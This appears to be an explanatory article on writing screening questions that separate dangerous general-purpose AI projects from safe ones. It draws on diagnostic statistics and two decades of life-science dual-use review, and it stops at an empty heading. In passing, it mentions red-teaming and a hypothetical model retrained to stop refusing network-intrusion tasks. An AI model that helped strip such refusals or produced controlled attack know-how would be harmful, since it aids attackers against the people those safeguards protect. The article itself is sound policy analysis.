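# Writing risk review questions that separate dangerous general-purpose AI projects from safe ones

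## Review screens and the problem general-purpose AI poses for them

A review screen is a short set of questions that an organisation asks about every project before the work starts or the product ships. The organisation uses the answers to decide which projects get a full review, and the rest go ahead. An answer or set of answers that sends a project to full review is called a flag. Organisations use screens because a full review takes time and specialists, and most projects do not warrant one.

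A form for biology laboratories from COGR, an association of American research universities, is a typical review screen. A researcher whose answers are flagged has to contact the university's review committee, help assemble the documents, and hold off on the work until the committee (and sometimes the funder) gives guidance. A researcher who answers "No" to every question can go ahead, but should watch for changes that would alter an answer. COGR calls the form a "preliminary screening device" and leaves the final decision to the committee and the funder.

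### Who runs screens, and what follows from a flag

Funders and universities screen research. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a scientist who wants federal money for life-science work must state in writing whether the project meets the government's definition of dangerous research. The government does not fund projects that meet the definition, and any project that might meet it needs a risk-benefit assessment and a recommendation from an independent body.

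Export-control offices screen goods, software and technical information leaving a country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between controls on listed items, controls on particular recipients, and "catch-all" rules for unlisted items. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, catch-all rules apply when an item is bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. If an item is flagged, the exporter needs a licence, which the government can refuse. Items on the EU's list, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) amended, need such a licence before they leave the Union.

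AI companies screen their own models before release. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes red-teaming as the most common way to find out whether a system could serve a harmful purpose. In red-teaming, testers pose as hostile users and try to get harmful help from the system. A bad result can lead a company to restrict access to the model, or to add safeguards if it has set in advance a level of ability that requires them.

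In all of these settings, the first answers usually come from someone who wants the project to go ahead, such as a scientist seeking a grant, an exporter seeking a sale or a company planning a launch. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees who believe their company wants to ship products may underplay risks or fail to test for new ones. A screening question has to work even when the person answering it would rather not report a risk.

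### Why a list works for a narrow technology

Many screens check projects against a list. Until July 2026, US policy used a two-part test to single out a class of biology projects, according to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*. The project had to involve a listed pathogen or toxin, and the researcher had to have reason to expect a listed result, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or causes worse disease. *DURC Agents and Experiments*, a page for researchers at the Medical University of South Carolina, lists agents including Ebola virus, Marburg virus and the botulinum toxins.

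A laboratory that breeds wheat or studies sleep in mice can answer such a question immediately, and an inspector can check the answer by looking in the freezer. Very few laboratories have to answer yes. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who in the United States may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, had 230 registered organisations in 2024 across universities, companies and government laboratories.

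Export lists do the same with measurements. A typical entry covers computer-controlled lathes that can return to a set position to within 0.9 micrometres over a travel of less than a metre. A human hair is about 70 micrometres thick. Ordinary workshop lathes are far less precise, so their makers can ignore the entry. The entry also exempts lathes built specially for making contact lenses, provided that the controller accepts only ophthalmic software and the lathe has no vacuum chuck to hold other kinds of work. The exemption makes sense because a machine with these limits can do little else.

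Most EU exports fall outside such a list. Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, or 3% of all the goods the EU sold to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The Commission valued the 487 transactions that member states refused at €0.2 billion, or about €1 for every €390 they allowed. These figures measure money, not shipments, and they omit harmful exports that nobody thought to list. But they show that the listed features are rare, so officials have time to examine closely the exports that have them.

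That rarity does most of the work. Suppose every lathe on the market met the 0.9 micrometre standard. The entry would be just as clear and just as easy to check, but it would flag the whole trade, and an official would learn nothing from a yes. (The likelihood ratio, which compares how often dangerous and safe projects raise a flag, puts a number on this.)

A screen based on a list misses whatever the list's writers left off. The US policy of July 2026 replaces the limited list of pathogens with a test based on the potential consequences of the research, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). The new test still starts from a physical biological agent. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even work that designs new forms of biological agent, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. An AI project can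 therefore pass this screen without anyone judging how dangerous it is.

### Why general-purpose AI gets the same answer every time

Something is dual use if it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Export-control law uses the term more narrowly, for items with both civilian and military applications. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, note that people need kitchen knives daily and that these knives also account for at least half of knife crimes. They argue that the mere possibility of a bad use is too broad a test, and suggest looking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

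General-purpose AI is a model or method that people can use for a wide range of tasks its makers did not specifically target. A chatbot that helps a tenant write to a landlord can also fix a spreadsheet and explain a knitting pattern. A camera system that only reads number plates at a car park barrier is not general-purpose.

Nearly everything a general-purpose system does well is dual use. For example, a system that can find flaws in a program for its owner to fix can also find them for a thief. Goldstein and Sastry describe an "almost endless universe" of possible malicious uses.

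A committee might receive three applications. A hospital team wants a model that summarises patients' notes for its own doctors. A start-up wants to build a homework tutor. A third group plans to take a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, train it to stop refusing to do so, and release it for anyone to download. The committee asks each applicant two common screening questions.

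- "Could this be misused?" The honest answer is yes from everyone. A criminal could use the summariser to pick out patients to blackmail, and the tutor could write fraudulent emails.
- "Is it designed to cause harm?" The answer is no from everyone. The third group says that it is making a tool for security testers, and it may well mean it.

The committee now has six answers, and none of them helps it to tell the third application from the first.

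The same yes for every model also appears in tests of real models. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes an experiment that the Law Reform Institute ran with a specialist in American arms-export rules. They checked whether publicly available models from four leading US developers could produce technical information that those rules would probably control. Every model did, in at least one category of military equipment. The experiment was a proof of concept and was not meant to measure how good each model was. But a screen that asked "Can the system produce controlled technical data?" would have flagged every model in the group.

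More rigorous testing does not fix the question, because it is so difficult to show that misuse is impossible. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a system that fails at a harmful task today may succeed with a better prompt, extra software tools or another try. They also think that success at a related task can be enough to make misuse plausible. If a system can invent harmless new chemical formulas, it might well be able to invent harmful ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that current tests across the field are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A careful reviewer asked whether misuse is possible will therefore answer yes by default.

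Carrying the life-science categories over to AI has the same effect. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote seven of them for AI. Making a pathogen more harmful became, among other things, using a language model for disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks. Making a pathogen easier to spread became altering code or text to hide malicious activity. Any capable language model fits these descriptions, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that. They would class powerful generative AI research in general as dual use research of concern, the label US policy gave to life-science work that someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. Their reason is partly political, since they want society to take more notice of what generative AI can do. A label on the whole field may serve that purpose, but it doesn't help a committee with forty AI proposals and time to read four decide which four to read.

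Questions about design fail in the opposite direction. Export rules cover software that is "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item and technical information that is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. SIPRI finds that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that in most cases they would not count as "required", even when the finished model is controlled. Widening the rule to cover every widely applicable model would, in SIPRI's view, seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

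European lawmakers faced the same problem with the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* recounts that after ChatGPT arrived, lawmakers had to fit systems with multiple, shifting purposes into a framework made for narrow systems.

Asking about purpose has a further weakness that is not specific to AI. In 2005, scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, they added a statement late in the paper's revision that the fundamental purpose of the work was to help protect public health. The statement may be entirely true, but a team with worse motives could easily have written the same one. Sincere answers also have limits. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones (2026) argues that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks the harms that arise later, as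 other people pass the research on and put it to new uses.

Lists can still be useful for some AI, because some models and training data are specific to one narrow use. SIPRI observes that the way a developer selects and labels data can reveal what the finished model is for, and it suggests new list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. Lists are harder to apply to models that developers offer for almost any use.

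### What a better question would have to find out

For the purposes of a screen, a dangerous project is one that materially raises the chance of severe harm, given its likely users and safeguards. The word "materially" excludes things like kitchen knives, which add almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Users and safeguards are part of the definition because the same model can be safe behind a hospital's login and dangerous as a free download. Goldstein and Sastry similarly note that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might attempt it, as well as on the model.

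By this definition, the hospital's summariser is almost certainly safe. The network-intrusion model is probably dangerous, though that depends a good deal on what attackers can already get elsewhere.

Marginal uplift is how much more able someone is to cause a given harm with the system than without it. Similarly, a satellite navigation device greatly helps a visitor in a strange city but barely helps a taxi driver who has worked there for twenty years. The baseline is the set of tools and knowledge a person is assumed to have without the system. The navigation device saves the visitor a lot of time if she would otherwise use a paper map, but hardly any if she already has a phone with maps on it.

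The same comparison distinguishes between AI projects that the question "could it be misused?" treats alike. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a case study of the help a chatbot gives with surveillance, scored whether each response contained harmful operational content such as working code. It concludes that such a yes-or-no score cannot capture dual use, and that it is more useful to ask whether a response gives a potential attacker a meaningful advantage over information available elsewhere. It identifies aggregation as the main risk with consumer chatbots, because one conversation can bring together hardware specifications, code and diagrams that a person would otherwise spend much longer piecing together from technical documents. Someone who asks only whether each piece is public will miss the time saved.

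Biological and chemical weapons are a graver example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that information relevant to them is already on the internet, but adds that general-purpose AI lets novices find it and put it in context faster than internet searches alone would. The baseline in that comparison is a novice with a search engine. The same system might add much less for an expert who has a laboratory and colleagues to ask. Posting the group's network-intrusion model changes little if an equally capable model is already free to download, but it could change a great deal if attackers have only search engines and older tools.

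Screening questions can cover uplift, which comes in degrees, so the answers can differ from one project to the next. Questions about intent cover what the people behind a project are trying to do and what they expect others to do with the result. Questions about context cover who will have access and behind what safeguards, and an outsider can sometimes check the answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users' institutional affiliation, or running the "know-your-customer" checks used in banking, because this kind of information is hard to fabricate.

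## What makes an answer informative

An answer to a screening question is informative if it gives a reviewer reason to change her estimate of how likely the project is to be dangerous. If she would make the same estimate after a yes as after a no, she can drop the question. Doctors, psychologists and exam writers have had to work out how informative an answer is, and most of their methods also apply to screening questions in risk reviews.

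### A thousand projects and two questions

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 AI proposals, of which 10 are dangerous. The base rate, which is the share of dangerous projects, is then 1%. The funder does not know which 10 are dangerous, and it has to choose a question for its form.

Question A is "Could this be misused?" The answer is yes for all 10 dangerous projects and for 970 of the 990 safe ones. The other 20 are things like a program that counts bolts in a tray.

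Question B is "In testing, did the system complete any task on the attached list that freely available tools could not?" The list contains harmful tasks, such as breaking into a company's network. This question flags 8 of the dangerous projects and 50 of the safe ones.

A question's sensitivity is the share of dangerous projects it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe projects it flags. Its likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate.

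| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects flagged (of 10) | 10 | 8 |
| Safe projects flagged (of 990) | 970 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 98% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.02 | 15.8 |
| Share of flagged projects that are dangerous | 1.0% | 13.8% |

A reviewer who opens a file from A's pile has a 1.0% chance of finding a dangerous project, the same as if she picked a file at random. In B's pile, about one file in seven describes a dangerous project.

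Exam writers make a similar comparison with the discrimination index, which is the share of high-scoring students who get a question right minus the share of low-scoring students who do. Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Dimension-corrected discrimination index*, traces the index to work from the 1930s. According to *Item Discrimination Indices*, a question with an index of zero or less undermines the test. If the funder subtracts the false-positive rate from the sensitivity in the same way, A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.75.

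Questionmark, a testing-software company, cites a textbook finding that exam questions discriminate best when about half the candidates get them right. This does not carry over to risk review questions. A perfect question for this funder would flag only the 10 dangerous projects in 1,000, and a question that flagged half of the 1,000 would send at least 490 safe projects to review.

### From a flag to the odds of danger

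The likelihood ratio is useful because it fits directly into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, which here means the number of dangerous projects for each safe one:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The funder starts with odds of 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A flag from B multiplies them by 15.84, which gives 8 to 50. A flag from A multiplies them by 1.02, which gives 1 to 97.

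The base rate of dangerous projects matters as much as the question. If 100 of the 1,000 projects were dangerous, B's flags would be right 64% of the time. If only one were, they would be right less than 2% of the time, with the same wording and the same error rates. Base rates matter in tests of AI models too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that models refused requests for sexual content and requests for violent or extremist content at similar rates in a benchmark. But users ask for sexual content far more often, so its estimated frequency in real use was about ten times higher.

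In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) works backward from the rule to calculate how strong a flag must be in tools that predict which defendants will commit violence while awaiting trial. At a base rate of 1%, a flag is right half the time only if its likelihood ratio is at least 99, and three times in four only if it is at least 297. Pollanen puts current pretrial tools at roughly 2 to 6. Question B has a much higher likelihood ratio than those tools, but its flags are still wrong six times in seven. That error rate is far too high to justify locking somebody up, but it may be acceptable when a flag only leads someone to read a proposal carefully.

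Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. They complained that nobody could check this for most tests because base rates were "virtually never reported".

Question B does not meet their standard. A funder that called every project safe would classify 990 projects correctly. If it called B's flagged projects dangerous and the rest safe, it would classify 948 correctly. A screen does better than calling every project safe only if more than half of its flags are right, which at this base rate requires Pollanen's ratio of 99. But counting correct decisions gives a needless review the same weight as a missed danger, and few funders would agree with that.

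A busy official can also easily mistake sensitivity for the chance that a flagged project is dangerous. B flags 80% of dangerous projects, but only 14% of the projects it flags are dangerous. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen saw their own colleagues make this mistake.

Experts make related mistakes. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected base rates to some degree when they answered written scenarios. One scenario concerned a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, with a starting probability of 5%. The scan catches 85% of fractures and wrongly flags 25% of healthy wrists, so the probability of a fracture after a positive scan is only about 15%.

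### Scoring both answers at once

The likelihood ratio of a flag doesn't measure how many dangerous projects get no flag. Suppose the funder asked "Is a group under UN sanctions paying for this project?" and the question flagged one of ten dangerous projects and no safe ones. Its likelihood ratio would be infinite, even though it missed nine dangerous projects.

Mutual information takes account of both answers. It is the average amount by which learning the answer reduces uncertainty, and its unit is the bit. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, explains that one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For a yes-or-no matter with probability p, the uncertainty is:

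−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a base rate of 1% this comes to 0.081 bits per project. The figure is low because someone who guesses "safe" every time will nearly always be right.

Question B flags 58 of the 1,000 projects. Each flagged project has an uncertainty of 0.579 bits, which is higher than before the question was asked, because a reviewer now has real reason to wonder about it. Each of the other 942 has an uncertainty of 0.022 bits. The average over all 1,000 is 0.054 bits, so B has removed about 0.027 bits per project, or a third of the original uncertainty.

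Question A leaves 0.082 bits of uncertainty about each of the 980 projects it flags and none about the 20 it clears. On average, it removes about 0.0003 bits per project, so B is about 90 times as informative. The question about sanctions removes 0.007 bits, a quarter as much as B, even though its ratio is infinite.

*Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, a review of this literature, treats mutual information as the accepted measure of how much a diagnostic test reveals. Mutual information also works for answers that come in degrees. Benish describes a heart test in which doctors measure how far one part of an electrical trace drops during exercise. They can sort the drop into six bands or record only whether it reaches one millimetre. For most starting probabilities, the yes-or-no version loses about a third of the information. The funder might similarly learn more by asking how many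 of the listed tasks the system completed and recording the number.

### Adding a second question

Of the 58 projects that B flags, 50 are safe. Some of the safe ones may be powerful models that will stay on a locked server where only three named researchers can use them. The funder can ask all 58 projects a second question: "Will anyone outside the project be able to use the system without the developers checking who they are?"

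Suppose the second question flags 7 of the 8 dangerous projects in the group and 10 of the 50 safe ones. Its likelihood ratio within the group is 4.375 (87.5% divided by 20%). The odds that a project is dangerous rise from 8:50 to 7:10, so 41% of the 17 remaining projects are dangerous, a higher share than either question could have produced alone.

The second question helps because it covers something that B does not. If the funder had instead asked "Does the system outperform free tools at anything on the list?", the same 58 applicants would have said yes again, the 8 with dangerous projects and the 50 with safe ones. The likelihood ratio within the group would be 1, so the odds would stay at 8 to 50.

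A repeated question can also mislead a reviewer who treats the two answers as separate evidence. The reviewer would multiply the odds by 15.84 twice and conclude that a flagged project had a 72% chance of being dangerous, when the true figure is 14%. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) warn in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that including the same information twice artificially doubles its weight. A long form can cause this error if five of its questions ask about capability in slightly different words, because five yeses may be little stronger as evidence than one.

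In practice, two tests usually provide some of the same information. Benish analyzes data on 1,057 patients whom doctors checked for deep vein blood clots. A checklist based on each patient's history and examination gave 0.111 bits of information on average, and a blood test gave 0.125. Together they gave 0.197 bits, which is 0.039 less than the sum. A funder choosing between two candidate questions should therefore compare how much each would add to the answers it already has, because the question that looks more informative alone may add less.

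### What a miss costs

Bits measure only uncertainty. Benish points out that when a patient with a 50-50 chance of survival dies, the news carries as much information as a coin landing heads. To choose between screens, the funder also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be.

B misses two dangerous projects, one of which might be very good at a harmful task that nobody thought to put on the list. A misses none, but it sends 920 more safe projects to review. So A is the better screen if one miss costs more than 460 needless reviews. If each review costs $5,000, that is $2.3 million, and a serious attack on a hospital network could easily cost more.

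The same calculation works for the other options. The table is based on the assumptions that a full review always recognises a dangerous project and that asking the questions takes no resources.

| Screen | Needless reviews | Dangerous projects missed | Cheapest if one miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews at all | 0 | 10 | under 1.4 needless reviews |
| B, then the second question | 10 | 3 | 1.4 to 40 needless reviews |
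| B alone | 50 | 2 | 40 to 460 needless reviews |
| A alone | 970 | 0 | over 460 needless reviews |

A comes out best in the last row, despite providing almost no information, because it sends nearly everything to review. A funder that can do 980 reviews hardly needs a screen, but most funders can't do that many. If there is only time for 60 reviews, a funder using A has to pick 60 of its 980 flagged projects at random, and on average it catches fewer than one dangerous project. With B, it can review all 58 flagged projects and catch 8 dangerous ones.

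Based on the table, the second question also seems better suited to sorting the queue than to filtering it. Filtering would drop a dangerous project that B had caught, which is a mistake if one miss does more harm than 40 needless reviews. If the funder sorts the queue instead, specialists can read the 17 projects flagged by both questions first and the other 41 afterwards.

In general, reviewers should examine a group of projects whenever the projects' odds of being dangerous exceed the harm of a needless review divided by the harm of a miss. Swets and colleagues likewise say that medical and security tests should use a more lenient cut-off when the condition is common or very important to catch. They add that, for a test of fixed accuracy, a more lenient cut-off always brings more false alarms along with the extra catches. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California,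 explains in a report on screening air passengers that this happens because some dangerous people will score lower than some harmless ones, however accurate the algorithm.

Sometimes the funder should not ask a question. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease. Doctors should neither test nor treat below the lower cut-off, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. If a team announces that it will release an unrestricted tool for breaking into networks, the funder can likewise send the proposal straight to full review.

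The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows how hard it can be to choose a cut-off when the base rate is very low. Its example has 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a lie detector that is more accurate than the research gives reason to expect. With a lenient cut-off, the test catches 8 spies and wrongly fails 1,598 loyal employees. With a strict one, it wrongly fails only 39 loyal employees but catches only 2 spies. The likelihood ratio is about 5 with the lenient cut-off and about 51 with the strict one, so a funder that picked the question with the highest ratio could miss most of the dangerous projects.

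The Council called this an unacceptable choice. It advised that if agencies use the test at all, a failed test should only trigger an investigation, never justify action against an employee. It also observed that doctors who screen for rare conditions with an imperfect test usually have a more accurate one to follow it, but there is no such follow-up for the polygraph. A funder is better placed if its full review can tell dangerous projects from safe ones. If it can't, reviewers will misjudge the projects even when a very good screen sends them the right ones.

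### Wordings that destroy information

The simplest fault in a question is that nearly every applicant answers it the same way. Question A has this fault, and so does "Will the team follow all applicable laws?", to which every applicant says yes.

Another fault is asking two questions in one. The Pew Research Center gives the example of asking how much confidence people have in President Obama to handle domestic and foreign policy. Someone who trusts him on only one of the two has no good answer. On a funder's form, the equivalent might be "Will the system use medical or security data?" A hospital that wants to summarise its patients' notes would answer yes, and so would a group that wants to release a network-intrusion model. Separate questions about medical and security data would distinguish the two projects.

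Undefined words of degree also make a question less informative, but the problem is harder to notice. Suppose the funder replaced question B with "Does the system give significant help to attackers?" without defining "significant". Half of the applicants might read the word strictly and answer as they would have answered B, while the other half read it loosely and answer as they would have answered A. If this split is the same among dangerous and safe projects, the question flags about 9 dangerous projects and 510 safe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1.7, and it yields less than a fifth of the information that B does. Experiments have shown that reviewers also read such words differently from one another.

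The National Research Council found this problem in lie-detector tests. A question about a specific event, such as whether someone took a file home yesterday, has little ambiguity. But agencies that screen their staff have to ask general questions, such as whether a person ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. Without clear criteria, neither the employee nor the examiner may know whether a "no" is truthful. The Council saw no sign of stable, agreed criteria at any agency that used the tests.

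A review question gets more informative answers when it states what separates dangerous projects from safe ones. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found that adding examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules helped all 23 AI classifiers in the test catch more violations and reduced false alarms for 21 of them.

Finally, only the applicant can judge the answers to some questions, such as "Do you believe that the benefits outweigh the risks?" and "Is the team committed to responsible use?" A reviewer has nothing to compare these answers with, so the applicants who most need checking can say whatever they like. If B relied only on the applicants' word, and half of the 8 dangerous teams it catches falsely answered no, its likelihood ratio would fall from 15.8 to 7.9. It is safer to ask for a fact that an auditor could check, such as whether people need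 an approved account to download the model.

### Why sensitivity is so hard to measure

All the calculations so far rely on knowing which 10 projects are dangerous. A real funder does not have this knowledge, which statisticians call ground truth.

Waiting to see what happens does not show which projects are dangerous. Severe harms are rare, and a dangerous project makes them more likely but not certain, so most dangerous projects may never cause any. When a review stops a project, nobody finds out what the project would have done.

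If the funder treated the full review's verdict as the truth, B would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. The reviewers would find 8 dangerous projects, all flagged by B, because the two that B missed never reached them. Swets and colleagues warn against this kind of circularity and say that the test under study should not affect how investigators determine the truth.

Reviewing a random sample of the cleared projects avoids the circularity, but it takes a lot of work. B clears 942 projects, of which 2 are dangerous. If the funder fully reviewed 100 of the 942 at random, it would have an 80% chance of missing both. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to review about 730.

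Small samples leave a question's accuracy uncertain, even if a funder could learn which projects were dangerous. If B had caught 8 dangerous projects out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 44% to 97%. A record with no errors also leaves some uncertainty. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety screen for AI systems that design genomes, reports that the screen refused none of 288 legitimate plans. The 95% upper bound on its rate of wrongful refusals was still about 1%, assuming the plans were independent of one another. To show with the same confidence that a question catches at least 99% of dangerous projects, a funder would need to test it on 299 of them with no misses. At a base rate of 1%, that means screening about 30,000 proposals.

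The false-positive rate is much easier to estimate than sensitivity, because safe projects are plentiful. To estimate sensitivity, a funder can write test cases whose answers it already knows and mix them with the real applications. But these test cases may make the questions look more accurate than they are. Most lie-detector research used mock crimes, in which the researchers knew who was lying but the liar had little at stake. The National Research Council concluded that the accuracy figures were almost certainly too high for real investigations.

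A funder can catch at least the worst questions without knowing which projects are dangerous. BYU's *Item Statistics and Analysis*, a university text on testing, lists the share of students who answer a question correctly as one of the basic checks on an exam. The equivalent for a screen is the share of applicants who say yes. If 980 of 1,000 say yes and the funder is confident that only about 10 projects are dangerous, then at least 970 of the yeses must be false alarms, and the likelihood ratio can be at most 1.02. A low share of yeses doesn't prove that a question is good, since a question that flagged 58 projects at random would also have a low share, and it would usually catch none or only one of the 10 dangerous projects.

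## What two decades of life-science screening found

Biologists have screened research for dual use since the early 2000s and have the longest record of doing so. That record covers about 90,000 journal submissions and an unknown number of grant applications. Nearly all of the published figures are counts of flags, and hardly anyone has re-examined the projects that raised none.

### From "dual use" to "of concern"

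In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents inserted a gene into the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many mice, including immunised and genetically resistant ones, and other scientists worried that the same change could make smallpox deadlier. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes the mousepox paper as a prime example of the work that led security advisers to ask for controls on what biologists publish. Earlier controls had mostly dealt with who could hold dangerous microbes.

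In 2003 the US National Academies proposed that biosafety committees review seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before they began. These were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which hosts a pathogen can infect
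- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The first six describe a laboratory result, so a virologist can usually say whether an experiment aims to produce one. The seventh is closer to the question "could this be misused?", because it depends on what somebody else might do.

In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, defined dual use research as legitimate work that could yield information someone could misuse. Nearly all life science fits that description, so the board added a narrower category, dual use research of concern (DURC). It covered research that, on current understanding, could be "reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that could be "directly misapplied" to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

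The government's 2014 policy narrowed the category again. The threat now had to be "significant" and have "broad potential consequences". Institutions only had to assess work with 15 listed agents, and only for seven kinds of experiment (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*).

The two phrases from 2007 improve on asking whether misuse is possible. "Reasonably anticipated" should exclude far-fetched scenarios, and "directly misapplied" should exclude results that would take years of further work to turn into a weapon. But neither phrase sets a threshold, so reviewers have to decide how likely an outcome must be to count as reasonably anticipated, and how many further steps still count as direct.

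### Why reviewers flagged so little

Rappert collected figures from journals and funders that had adopted such reviews. The last row of the table comes from *Research Reviews*, a page by ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department (HHS). That row covers a separate framework for research that could create enhanced pandemic pathogens.

| Screen | Projects screened | Flagged | Refused because of the risk |
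|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | not stated |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | not stated | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | not stated | 2 | 0 |
| HHS pandemic-pathogen framework, to 2024 | not stated | 4 | 2, at least in part |

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical funder, turned down both of its later applications, but on scientific merit. Nature's publisher flagged about one submission in 2,600, and the microbiology journals sent about one in 5,300 for extra review. The microbiology journals' lower rate might seem surprising, since they specialize in microbes rather than covering all of biology, but the two publishers may have used different standards for a flag, and three cases are too few to support a comparison.

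One explanation for these numbers is that very little of the research was dangerous. Most biology papers have nothing to do with pathogens, and a senior US official reportedly said that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had never, in recent decades, decided in hindsight that it should not have funded or published a project. The other explanation is that the questions failed to identify most of the dangerous research.

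The figures from Nature's publisher fit both. If one in 10,000 of the 74,000 submissions was dangerous, there were about 7, and the editors could have caught them all while also flagging 21 safe papers. If one in 100 was dangerous, there were 740, and the editors missed at least 712, because they flagged only 28 papers in total. So we don't know what share of dangerous papers the screen caught, but it can't have flagged much more than 0.04% of safe ones. It placed almost no burden on safe research, and any serious failure must have come from missing dangerous papers.

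Rappert gives several reasons to suspect that the screening missed something. US spending on biodefence research rose by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of that money went to the kind of work that the categories describe, yet the number of flags stayed tiny. The screens also relied on scientists to notice that their own work was dangerous, and many studies have found that few of them think about misuse. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six reported changing something about their research, such as whom they worked with or what they published, because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of the people contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply. Still, the formal screens picked up very little of this concern.

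Reviewers looked at one experiment or paper at a time, which may also have kept them from seeing danger. A single paper rarely adds much to what earlier papers made possible. The 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus came at the end of a long series of funded and published studies. A reviewer who compares each step only with the one before it may find nothing to object to, even if the whole series helps an attacker a great deal.

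Even a reviewer who noticed a danger had no agreed way to assess it. Rappert points out that reviewers had to judge whether unspecified people might use a finding to develop an unspecified weapon at an unspecified time. They also tended to assume that research would bring benefits, while asking for evidence of the risks. Flagging a danger could make a project look more valuable, because a finding that helps an attacker may also help someone preparing a defence.

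More openness would help, but even complete figures on flags and verdicts would leave out the dangerous projects that nobody flagged. *High Risk Research* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that HHS tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens but does not report this more widely. GAO recommended that HHS publish key information on its risk reviews, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

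### The H5N1 papers

The best-known flagged case also casts doubt on the full reviews. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper showing how a mutated H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets. Until then, scientists had known H5N1 to spread only through direct contact.

Reviewers using the National Academies' list would have flagged both projects before they started, since making a pathogen spread more easily is one of its seven categories. But the government had still not officially responded to NSABB's 2007 plan for reviewing such work from the outset. The board therefore judged finished manuscripts, when the only decision left was how much to publish.

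The board first recommended that the journals publish the papers without certain details. About 40 flu researchers then agreed to pause such work, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 heard unpublished information about the experiments and favoured publishing in full. In late March the board reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, one of them by 12 votes to 6. According to Rappert, it cited new information that made immediate misuse seem less likely and the benefits to public health seem greater. In a letter that leaked to the press, one dissenting member complained of "a bias toward finding a solution" and of too little attention to a proper analysis of risks and benefits.

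The board had new evidence and may have been right to change its mind. But anyone using its verdicts to score a screening question has to choose between two answers that the same experts gave a few months apart. In one case, a third of them dissented from the second answer. The board's framework set out who should review a project and in what order, but did not explain how to weigh a benefit against a risk.

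Later reviews of similar work also took a long time. Two of the four projects in the HHS record were studies of how bird flu viruses spread between mammals or through the air. Both passed scientific peer review in 2013, lost their funding for the risky experiments in a government-wide pause in 2014, and went to HHS for a risk review in 2018. HHS found them acceptable with changes, and they received funding in 2019. The reviewers rejected the pandemic-pathogen parts of the other two projects. Four cases are far too few to show whether reviewers rejected the right work.

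### How practitioners read the wording

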